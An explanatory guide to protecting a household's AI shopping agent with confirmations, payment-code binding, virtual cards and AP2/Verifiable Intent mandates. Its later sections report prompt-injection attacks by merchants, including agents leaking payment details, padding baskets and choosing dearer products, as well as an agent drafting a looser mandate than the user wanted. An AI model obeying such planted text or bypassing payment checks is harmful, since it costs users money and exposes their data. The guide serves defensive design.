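| What it sees | The user's task, the pages and the requests to every site in that browser | The complete order and the service's own records, but nothing on other sites |
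| How it fails | The sitemap is incomplete or out of date, or the agent uses a different browser | The service takes the agent for the user, or another form has no check |

The shop is the better place to check the order itself, because it calculates the final price rather than reading it from a page, and its check works whichever browser the agent uses. The browser is better for jobs that involve several sites. It can stop an agent that has read the user's email from sending the contents to an unrelated site, which the shop couldn't detect.

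Neither check is much use to the household until its shop takes part or someone else writes a sitemap. When one becomes available, the user should test it, because a limit that has stopped working looks the same as one the agent hasn't yet reached. The user can set the cap at $1, ask the agent to order something cheap but over $1 that is easy to cancel, and see whether the order goes through.

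## Asking the user to confirm single actions

A confirmation is the user's approval of one action just before it takes effect. It can catch mistakes that a spending cap misses, such as an order for an $80 gift card instead of $80 of groceries. This works only if the confirmation request shows the right details and the user reads them.

### Which actions to confirm

People stop reading confirmation prompts if every action triggers one, so an agent should ask only where a mistake would do real harm. How much harm a mistake does depends mainly on whether the user can reverse the action and who bears the loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, grades harm similarly, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

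For the shop and email accounts, a reasonable ranking is as follows, with the actions that most need a check at the top:

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a password or recovery address | Perhaps not, if the change locks the user out | The user, who may lose the whole account |
| Giving another person or program access | Only in part: the user can end the access but can't get back copied data | The user, and anyone who has written to them |
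| Sending a message | Rarely | The user and the recipient |
| Deleting something permanently | No | The user |
| Paying | Often, through a return or refund | The shop, the bank or the user |
| Filling a basket, saving a draft, moving mail to the bin | Yes | Usually nobody |

The shopping agent never needs to change a password or give anyone else access, so if the product allows it, the user should block the actions in the last row instead of being asked to confirm them. Confirmation is more useful for actions the task sometimes requires, such as paying.

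Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Still, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Reading alone can do irreversible harm, especially in a mailbox that receives login codes.

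For payments, the user's approval can decide who bears the loss. Under PSD2, the EU's current payments directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider, according to the law firm Ashurst. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, writes that the EU has no special regime for payments made by agents. It expects the outcome of disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

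A confirmation provides that proof, which can count against the user. Someone who taps "Approve" on a bad order without reading it may find it harder to get the money back than someone who never saw a prompt. Linklaters reports that the EU's planned replacement rules would make the payment provider liable if a fraudster initiated or changed a payment. It is less clear who would pay if a forged email misled the agent and the user then approved the order.

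### What makes a confirmation sound

The details on the confirmation screen should come from the account service, not the agent. An agent that has misread a page will describe its mistake as if it were correct, and one misled by an attacker may repeat the attacker's wording, as in Hossen's tests. For a purchase, the shop should display the items, address and total from its own record of the order.

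The agent also must not be able to press the confirm button itself, which it can do if the prompt is an ordinary page in a browser it controls. Sending the prompt to the user's phone or requiring a fingerprint avoids this.

A user's approval should cover only the details shown, so that any change requires a new one. It should also work only once and expire quickly. Otherwise, an agent could use Monday's approval to buy cat food on Friday, when the price may have gone up or someone else may have already bought it.

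### Binding an approval to $80

Suppose the household's bank and its app on the user's phone share a secret key. The bank can use HMAC, the function that signs macaroons, to tie an approval to one payment:

1. The shop asks the bank for $80.00.
2. The bank sends the app the shop's name, the amount, a random number and an expiry time.
3. The app displays "Pay Corner Pantry $80.00", and the user approves with a fingerprint.
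4. The app calculates a code from those details and returns it to the bank.
5. The bank repeats the calculation using the payment it is about to make, and pays only if the codes match.

If someone changes the amount to $800 after step 3, the bank's calculation gives a different result (the codes here are invented):

```
Approved:   HMAC(key, "Corner Pantry; 80.00 USD; 5f1c9a; 09:10")   -> 418902
Submitted:  HMAC(key, "Corner Pantry; 800.00 USD; 5f1c9a; 09:10")  -> 073655
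```

The bank refuses the payment. An attacker without the key would have to guess the new code, and each guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The random number lets the bank reject a second use of the same code, and nobody can extend the expiry time without changing the result.

The confirmation code is tied only to the payee and the amount, so it still matches if the agent swaps groceries for a gift card at the same price. To prevent that, the approval has to cover the items and the delivery address too, as in Yu and colleagues' design.

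### Dynamic linking in the EU

EU law already requires this kind of binding, called dynamic linking, for many online payments. PSD2 sets the general requirement, and Article 5 of a 2018 regulation gives the details. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, quotes the rule as requiring that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation also requires payment providers to protect the information displayed to the payer. Without that protection, an attacker could show the user $80 while the bank calculated a code for $800.

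The regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, so a provider may use an account number, which tells most people less than a shop's name would. It also exempts some payments from the check, including many under €30 and those to businesses the user has listed with the bank as trusted. A household that lists its grocery shop could therefore stop seeing prompts for the agent's orders.

Grocery totals can also change after checkout, for example when the shop substitutes an item. In a question to the European Banking Authority, one submitter reads the rule as covering changes during authentication, which would leave the bank to assess later changes in other ways. For an agent's order, it is safer to have the user approve a maximum and to ask them again if the final price exceeds it.

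PSD2 remains in force while the EU completes its replacement. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, with signature and publication to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox says most of the new Payment Services Regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before late 2028.

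### Secure Payment Confirmation

Secure Payment Confirmation is a web standard in development that puts the prompt in the browser. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes how a bank first registers a passkey for payments on the user's device. When the user later checks out at a shop:

1. The bank gives the shop the passkey's identifier and a random challenge for this payment.
2. The shop passes them to the browser, along with the payee, the total and the card.
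3. The browser shows these details in a way that a malicious page can't bypass.
4. If the user agrees, the device verifies them, for example by fingerprint, and the passkey signs the details and the challenge.
5. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which checks the signature and compares each detail with what the user should have seen.

For the weekly order, the main parts of the signed data would be:

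```json
{
  "type": "payment.get",
  "challenge": "cTdadDRrUm0",
  "payment": {
    "payeeOrigin": "https://shop.example",
    "total": {"currency": "USD", "value": "80.00"},
    "instrument": {"displayName": "Household card"}
  }
}
```

If the shop's page requests $800 instead, the browser shows $800. If someone edits the total after the user has approved it, the signature no longer matches. The request can stay open for at most an hour, and W3C's sample code allows six minutes. Some passkeys sync across a user's devices, so the browser can add a second signature from a key that stays on one device.

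The signed fields don't include the items or the address, so the gift card problem remains. Browser agents add another risk, because the specification defines a mode for testing websites in which the browser skips the prompt and acts as if the user had accepted it. The browser should first check that it is under automated control, but some browser agents work through that kind of control. The passkey would still need a fingerprint, but the user could give one without having seen the amount. Any product that runs an agent this way should keep the test mode off.

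The July 2026 version is a candidate for a W3C standard and needs two independent, working implementations before it can advance. Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge since August 2025, but none in Firefox or Safari. Edge is built on the same code as Chrome, so the two probably don't count as independent. A bank can't rely on this method for customers who use Safari on an iPhone.

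### Approval on a second device

An agent often reaches the checkout when the user isn't at the computer. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the OpenID standard that South recommends for this situation, separates the device that makes a request from the device that approves it. If the shop supported it, the weekly order would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the shop's authorization server, naming the user and the permission it wants.
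2. The server replies with an identifier and an expiry time, and the agent can get on with other work.
3. The server contacts the user's phone. The user proves who they are there, reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. The agent's software collects an access token, either by checking with the server at intervals or after the server notifies it. In another version, the server sends the token directly.
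5. The agent presents the token with the order.

An agent that controls only the user's computer can't press the confirmation button on their phone, but it may still influence what the phone displays. The confirmation request can include a short "binding message" that appears on both devices to help the user match them. The agent's software supplies that message, so a misled agent could label any purchase "weekly groceries".

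Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a request specify items and amounts, can fix this. The agent puts the items, the address and the $80 limit into the request, the phone displays them, and the server issues a token with the same terms. If the agent then tries to spend $800, the shop refuses the order. The shop has to support both standards, and the phone has to show the order's details more prominently than the agent's message.

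### Do people notice altered details?

Even when all these methods work perfectly, the user can approve the wrong thing. The classic experiment dates from when banks texted confirmation codes. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied systems that ask bank customers to confirm each transaction through a separate channel. Participants made payments in a simulated online bank by copying a code from a text message that also showed the destination account. The researchers then simulated an attacker who had changed the account number.

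Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security* reported on attacks in which a text message showed the wrong account number. Many participants copied the code without noticing. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when at least five digits were different, and 61% of the time when only one was.

The percentages are too old to apply directly to current banking apps. An unfamiliar shop name or an extra zero is also easier to spot than one wrong digit in an account number. But the participants had an intended account number to compare with the message. A user whose agent filled the basket may have no total in mind, so $74 for groceries would look as plausible as $52.

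One remedy is to have the user enter the important details instead of checking them. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, studied a scheme in which bank customers enter critical information on a trusted device. They argue that having people process the same information twice is inconvenient and needlessly makes them a weak point. With an agent, the user could type a limit of "80" into the shop's app before the agent starts, and the shop would compare the order with that limit. A signed purchase mandate, which the next section covers, can store such a limit for later orders.

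### Approval by habit

Coding agents provide the best recent data because they ask for permission often and their makers can count the answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test their attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

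Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. This suggests that people become less careful as they answer more prompts. But each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers may also have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with its automated reviewer, so someone with less at stake needs to check them.

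Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's own accounts. In their survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". According to the company's later figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

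All this evidence comes from people doing software work, who may face dozens or hundreds of technical requests a day. A household that confirms one grocery order a week sees far fewer prompts, all about things it knows well. Consumers may therefore pay more attention than these figures suggest, but they may also understand less about requests such as giving a program access to a mailbox. Neither Anthropic nor Salerno and colleagues measured how consumers respond.

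In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers, but the safety data it published cover only Claude Code.

### How often to ask

Frequent prompts give the user more chances to notice an action that is within every limit but still wrong, such as buying the right brand of cat food but the kitten version. Some users also want to stay involved. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task instead of only at the end. An early check can catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds a whole order around it.

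The case against frequent confirmation prompts is that each one makes the next less effective. If people refuse only one dangerous request in seven, a product that relies on prompts offers very little protection, and the user may still get the blame. In a study that compared permission designs with 113 people, participants had explicitly approved most of the agent's overreach.

The best compromise is usually to ask less often and put more useful information in each prompt. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they can judge a whole task, although they may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. The shopping agent could ask the user to confirm the whole basket once instead of each item separately, and the shop could list any changes from last week's order first.

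Batching confirmations can also hide a bad action among good ones. EU rules allow one authentication code to cover several payments if it is specific to their total and to the payees. In the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a submitter asks whether the payer must know about every payee in the batch. When an agent makes the purchases, the user should know about every payee, because a single total could conceal a payment to a stranger.

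A delay can replace some prompts. For example, a shop could accept an agent's order, notify the user and wait two hours before packing it, so the user has to act only if something is wrong. This treats silence as consent, so it is suitable only if the user is likely to see the message and can cancel free of charge. A longer delay suits a change of recovery address, if the service sends the warning to the old address.

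Undo works even better where the service can provide it. If the agent can move messages to the bin but can't empty it, the user doesn't need to approve each deletion. But undo can't recover a login code that the agent has sent to a stranger, so sending still needs to be blocked or require the user's confirmation.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that products distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, a user who refuses a $60 bag of cat food may soon get a request to approve a similar bag from another seller. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked. After ten approved grocery orders, the agent should still ask about the eleventh unless the user has deliberately changed the rule.

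## Limiting what the agent can spend

Unlike a confirmation prompt, a spending limit doesn't depend on the user paying attention every time, because the bank, the shop or the payment network refuses any payment that breaks it. The simplest limits come from the card the user gives the agent. Newer payment protocols use mandates, signed records of the agent's permissions that can restrict what it buys as well as how much it spends.

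### Virtual cards, balances and tokens

When a shop charges a card, it asks the card's issuer, usually a bank, to approve the payment. The issuer can't see what is being bought, but it can refuse a payment because of the shop, its type of business or the total. A household can use these controls to limit its agent's spending.

A virtual card is an extra card number that draws on an existing account. A single-use number stops working after one payment, so a thief who later copies it from the agent's logs can't use it. It suits one-off purchases better than a weekly order, because the user needs a new number each time. It can also fail if the shop ships an order in two parcels and charges for each. A merchant-locked number keeps working, but only at one shop, and many issuers let the user cap each payment or the monthly total.

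With a prepaid card, the agent can spend only the balance. The user should turn off automatic top-ups, which would otherwise remove the cap.

A card token is a substitute card number that works only in a particular setting, such as one phone's wallet. An issuer that creates a token for an agent can distinguish the agent's payments from the user's, apply separate limits to them and cancel the token without replacing the card.

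| Tool | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use virtual card | One payment, often up to a set amount | Anything the shop sells at that price |
| Merchant-locked virtual card | One shop, often with a cap per payment or month | Gift cards, wrong goods or a new delivery address |
| Prepaid card | The total the agent can spend | Any shop that accepts the card |
| Agent token | One agent's payments, with any limits the issuer offers | Any goods within those limits |

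These tools protect only the payments that go through them. If the shop account also holds the user's main card, store credit or a pay-later option, the agent can use one of those instead, so the user should remove them first.

Mastercard and Visa have programmes that issue tokens to agents, called Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce respectively. Visa announced its programme in April 2025, with spending limits that the cardholder sets. In October that year it added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to shops. As with Web Bot Auth, the signature identifies the agent but doesn't restrict what it buys.

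### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to cover both the goods and the payment. The current version, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant, here the shop, supplies the final order and checks that the agent may buy those items.
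- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the shop.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and collects their approval.

One company can fill several roles. A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface, which must run on ordinary program code. Ordinary code must also do all the checking, whichever role is responsible for it.

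AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore tries to limit what a misled agent can do, which is the reason for this rule.

It does this with two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. The household therefore doesn't need to share what it eats with the wallet or its budget with the shop.

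Each mandate has a closed form, which authorises one specific order, and an open form, which sets limits for orders that the agent has yet to put together. (The first version of AP2 had an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate for the finished basket, and some research still uses those names.)

### The weekly order with the user present

If the user is there to approve the order, the purchase goes through these steps:

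1. The agent fills a basket with dish soap, coffee filters and cat food. The shop, Corner Pantry, signs a record of the order, which comes to $52.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards from the credential provider's list and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface displays the order and the payment. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
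4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its current version of the order and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt recording success or an error.

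Both mandates contain a hash of the order that the shop signed (the values here are invented):

```
hash(signed order: 3 items, 52.00 USD)  ->  "k7Qz..."

Checkout Mandate:  checkout_hash  = "k7Qz..."
Payment Mandate:   transaction_id = "k7Qz..."
```

If someone replaces the groceries with a $52 gift card after the user approves the order, the order's hash changes and the shop must refuse it. The EU's payment codes and Secure Payment Confirmation would not detect the swap because they don't cover the goods.

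Mandates are more useful when the agent shops alone. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often do the same job as a mandate when the user is present.

### The weekly order with the user absent

Before leaving the agent to work, the user approves a pair of open mandates on the trusted surface. For a 30-day trial at Corner Pantry, the main parts of the Payment Mandate could be:

```json
{
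  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "corner_pantry", "name": "Corner Pantry"}]},
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 8000},
    {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
     "frequency": "WEEKLY", "max_occurrences": 5},
    {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "USD", "max": 400.00}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "x": "8hTf...", "y": "Lw3c..."}},
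  "exp": 1799053200
}
```

The mandate limits the agent to one shop, $80 an order, one order a week and $400 in total. The `exp` field sets the expiry date, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The `cnf` field holds the agent's public key, so a thief can't use a stolen copy of the mandate without the matching private key, as with a key-bound access token.

Each week, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the order. The agent then writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the user's open mandates. The shop checks the goods against the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate. If either can't verify a limit, it must refuse, and the user can come back to approve that order directly.

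AP2 defines the per-order maximum in cents, so 8000 means $80, but its example budget is `1000.00`, apparently in dollars. One of its examples of the per-order maximum also uses a decimal figure, contrary to the definition. Developers will need to be careful, because confusing the two units could make a limit 100 times too high.

AP2 defines only two limits for an open Checkout Mandate, one on shops and one on items. The item limit would stop the agent from buying a gift card, because the basket may contain only listed products. But it also requires the basket to match the listed quantities exactly. If the household still has enough coffee filters one week, an order for just soap and cat food fails the check. The user could leave out the item list, but then the shop no longer checks what the agent buys.

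No standard limit covers the delivery address, so a forged delivery notice could still divert permitted groceries without breaking either mandate. Companies can define further limits, including one for addresses, but any shop that doesn't recognise a new limit has to refuse the order. Refusing is safer than ignoring the limit, but it means an address limit is useful only at shops that have adopted it.

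### How much the household could lose

Suppose the agent uses a card with a $5,000 credit limit, and nobody notices a problem or pays off the card for 30 days. With one order a week, the agent can order on the first day and again 7, 14, 21 and 28 days later:

```
orders in 30 days = 1 + (30 / 7, rounded down) = 5
most it can spend = 5 × $80 = $400
```

| Limits in force | Most the agent can spend in 30 days |
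|---|---|
| The card's credit limit only | $5,000 |
| $80 an order, any number of orders | $4,960 (62 orders) |
| $80 an order, one order a week | $400 (five orders) |

The limit on the number of orders accounts for nearly all of the reduction in what the agent could spend, although 62 orders would be easier to notice than one large one. The expiry date also matters, because a 90-day mandate would allow 13 orders, or $1,040.

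These figures are the largest possible bills, and the household could probably return some of the goods. The household could also lose money well within the limits. If the usual basket costs $52, a misled agent could add $28 of unwanted spending each week, or $140 over the five orders.

How a system defines "weekly" can change how many orders the agent can place. AP2 counts from the previous order. A system that counted calendar weeks could allow six orders in 30 days, because 30 days can overlap six calendar weeks. Setting `max_occurrences` to 5 prevents the sixth order.

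### Who keeps count

A weekly limit or a total budget works only if someone keeps count of earlier orders. AP2 requires the credential provider, and the card network if it takes part, to check every limit in the Payment Mandate, but doesn't specify which of them keeps the running total. If the mandate allows cards from two providers, each might count only the payments it handled and approve up to $400. A user can reduce this risk by naming a single card in the mandate.

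AP2's rules for enforcing single use are weaker still. If the user authorises one order, AP2 forbids the agent to present the same open mandate for two baskets at once, but the agent is the party most likely to have been misled. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping orders, but they don't have to.

AP2's documentation suggests a partial solution, in which ordinary code guards the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. A planted product description might still persuade the language model to order twice, but the code would refuse to sign the second mandate. This protects the user only if the agent's provider builds it properly, since the shop can't see how the agent stores its key.

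The same rule causes problems for legitimate weekly orders. An agent mustn't present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. A successful first order produces no rejection, so the rule, read literally, forbids the second week's order even though AP2 has a setting for weekly orders. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, interpret the requirements more sensibly: an agent may reuse an open mandate if its limits on frequency and budget allow it. They rate mandate reuse a medium risk, scoring it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents that could use one mandate at the same time.

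A monthly limit on the card itself is a useful second safeguard. The issuer sees every payment on the card, so it can add them up without help from the agent, the shop or another provider.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026. It provides evidence that an agent's purchase stayed within what the user authorised. It fits with AP2 but can also work with other payment protocols. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, builds the evidence in three layers:

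1. A credential provider signs a record linking the user's card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts from 24 hours to 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase, with one part for the payment network and another for the shop. This layer lasts about five minutes.

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one, so a verifier can trace a purchase back through the agent and the user to the card. If the user is present, their device signs the final order in the second layer, and no third layer is needed. In that case, the second layer is valid for about 15 minutes.

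Under the 30-day maximum, the household would have to renew its weekly order each month. This is a small nuisance, but it stops a forgotten agent from shopping indefinitely.

Verifiers can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop. Descriptions such as brand, size and colour are only informational. If the user describes the cat food as "for adult cats", that wording alone won't stop the agent from buying the kitten version. An individual draft submitted to the IETF points out that the limits also don't tie a purchase to conditions at the time the agent makes it. For example, the mandate would still be valid if the household had gone on holiday and nobody was there to receive the groceries.

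### Standards work and availability

On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees the contributions as complementary. AP2 defines how the parties communicate the user's consent, and Verifiable Intent gives them a common way to prove it.

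According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments, so the specifications might eventually work across both card networks. A second, new group covers how agents log in and prove whom they represent. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Amazon is involved even though it has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its shop.

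In May, the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* described the payment specifications as still in development, with the two contributions as a starting point. AP2's August documentation also describes the core specification as ongoing work within the alliance.

Households probably can't use these mandates at ordinary shops yet. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers. Google's checkout agent buys through a shop's website instead, and AP2 describes mandates for purchases made in the user's absence as something for "the near future". Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test in time for their August paper. In March, Fourez (2026) wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard would add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay "in the coming months". That plan was for payment companies and developers, and it doesn't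 establish that cardholders can now set their own mandates.

For now, a merchant-locked virtual card with limits of $80 per payment and $400 per month gives the household much of the same financial protection. The card doesn't check what the agent buys, and the shop may refuse agents.

### A larger mandate than the user wanted

Aviv and colleagues looked for ways to attack AP2 across five possible arrangements of agents, tools and shops. They listed 48 threats, including misleading product information, stolen keys and missing records. They rated eight of them "high" in at least one arrangement.

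Each threat's score starts as the average of two ratings out of ten, one for its conventional severity and one for how much agents add to it. The average is then reduced by 3% because the researchers demonstrated the attacks themselves rather than seeing criminals use them. For misleading information that reaches the agent before anyone signs, the ratings were 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.

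One person assigned the original scores. Eight others then rated 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score. The scores are therefore fairly reproducible. But they apply to systems with no additional protections, so readers can use them to rank dangers but not to predict how often real purchases will go wrong.

One of the demonstrations shows how a correct signature can cover the wrong limit. The user wants a camera for no more than $50:

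1. The seller's information claims that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
2. The agent writes an $80 maximum into the open Payment Mandate and leaves out the restriction on who may receive the money.
3. A second agent should catch the difference, but a software update has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the seller's explanation.
4. The trusted surface presents the higher limit as room for checkout costs, and the user approves it.
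5. The seller charges $80, which the mandate allows.

The problem arises because AP2 lets the agent draft the mandate that will restrict it. No one forged a signature or hid a field from the user. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, reject any figure above the user's own limit, and show when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee.

That check works only if the trusted surface gets the user's limit from somewhere other than the agent, for example by having the user type it in.

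### Merchants that manipulate the agent

Debi and colleagues published the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2, which they tested on its first version. They showed that planted text could change how an agent ranked products or make it reveal payment details. They ran ten trials of a single task, in which an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy basketball shoes, and didn't compare the results with those from ordinary listings or test a defence.

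Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested version 0.2 more thoroughly. In their experiments, the user is honest and a dishonest merchant controls the product descriptions. They studied three effects:

| What the merchant's text changes | Success rate | Trials | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another person's payment details | 90% | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
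| The basket has extra items or altered prices | 56% | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| The agent chooses a dearer product | 73.3% | 90 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

The first two attacks give the agent instructions, which a model can learn to distrust. The third gives it false information, such as that the cheaper product is no longer available and a more expensive one has replaced it. The agent's choice then seems reasonable, and nothing in the order looks wrong because it contains a real product at its advertised price.

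These rates come from two small, inexpensive models in the line that AP2's sample agents use. The researchers also refined the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, which raised the success rate of the first from 32% to 90% and of the second from 14% to 56%. A less determined or skilled attacker would therefore succeed less often. The third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model used for the first two.

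Larger models didn't reliably do better. The false claim succeeded at least 23.3% of the time with each of the 17 Google models tested, and 67.1% with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded 41.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested something else. Newer models may resist better, but a shop or bank usually can't choose which model its customers' agents run on.

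Louck and colleagues also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the most effective claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but when it found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the contrast is clear, and a shopping agent normally gets its product information from web pages.

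The researchers reported the payment-details attack to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and began work on a fix. Their reports on the false claims were still under review when they wrote the paper.

### Limits left empty

AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage from a misled agent, which works only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases with the user present, sets no limits in either mandate. The software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The other sample agent, which shops in the user's absence, sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees.

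The omission is less serious when the user is present, because the closed mandates already state the exact order and amount, and the user has to approve them. But the user is then the only check on a bad choice, and developers often copy sample code into their own products.

Where the limits exist, they work well against the problems they cover. Louck and colleagues tested the second agent's two kinds of limit on manipulated orders from 27 models. The list of payees rejected all 634 orders that redirected the payment. A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all 534 orders with inflated prices, and a tight maximum also stopped the 567 orders for a more expensive product. Neither limit caught any of the 597 orders in which the merchant had added an item without changing the total.

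A tight spending limit is hard to set for groceries because the total varies. The household chose an $80 limit for a basket that usually costs about $52 so that ordinary price changes wouldn't block the purchase. A dishonest merchant can therefore overcharge by about $28 without exceeding the limit.

### A defence and its gaps

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a system that adds a separate check for each kind of manipulation. Its main checks use ordinary code and don't try to judge whether a product description is honest.

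A-VIP protects payment details by not letting the agent specify which account to look up. Instead, the agent receives a single-use token tied to the current login, basket and merchant, so a planted instruction can't direct it to someone else's card.

To protect the basket, the software records each product and price when the merchant displays them. It then rejects an order that contains an item the merchant didn't show, a different price, a larger quantity than the user requested or a total that doesn't add up. It also checks that the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product. In the researchers' tests, these checks blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate orders.

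Checks against the product listings rejected none of the 68 orders in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because those orders matched the listings. For such orders, A-VIP compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the user's request. If the agent chose a more expensive one and the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP asks for confirmation. This comparison flagged all 68 orders.

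The drawback is that people often want the more expensive product. Among 24 legitimate requests of that kind, the rule triggered a confirmation prompt for all 16 without a stated budget and for none of the eight with one. Louck and colleagues therefore recommend stating a budget to avoid unnecessary prompts. But the rule treats the budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so the household's $80 limit would also prevent the prompt when a false stock notice leads the agent to buy a $60 bag of cat food instead of a $30 one.

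A-VIP also can't detect an unfair original price. It misses a deceptive product that is already the cheapest match, and an unwanted accessory that the merchant bundles into a single listing. Its prompts to the user work only if the user reads them.

An exact list of products in the Checkout Mandate would stop many of these substitutions, because the $60 bag wouldn't be on it. But whenever the usual brand ran out, the agent would have to ask the user or leave the order unfinished. For cat food, the protection seems worth that inconvenience. An exact list is less practical for someone who wants the agent to find a good laptop.

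### What a valid signature proves

AP2 allows two ways to sign a mandate, and the meaning of the signature depends partly on who signs. In one, the user's device signs each mandate with a digital credential issued to the user by an outside party, such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the agent collects the user's approval on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval. If the company's screen was misleading, or the agent got access to the signing key, the mandate would look the same as a properly approved one.

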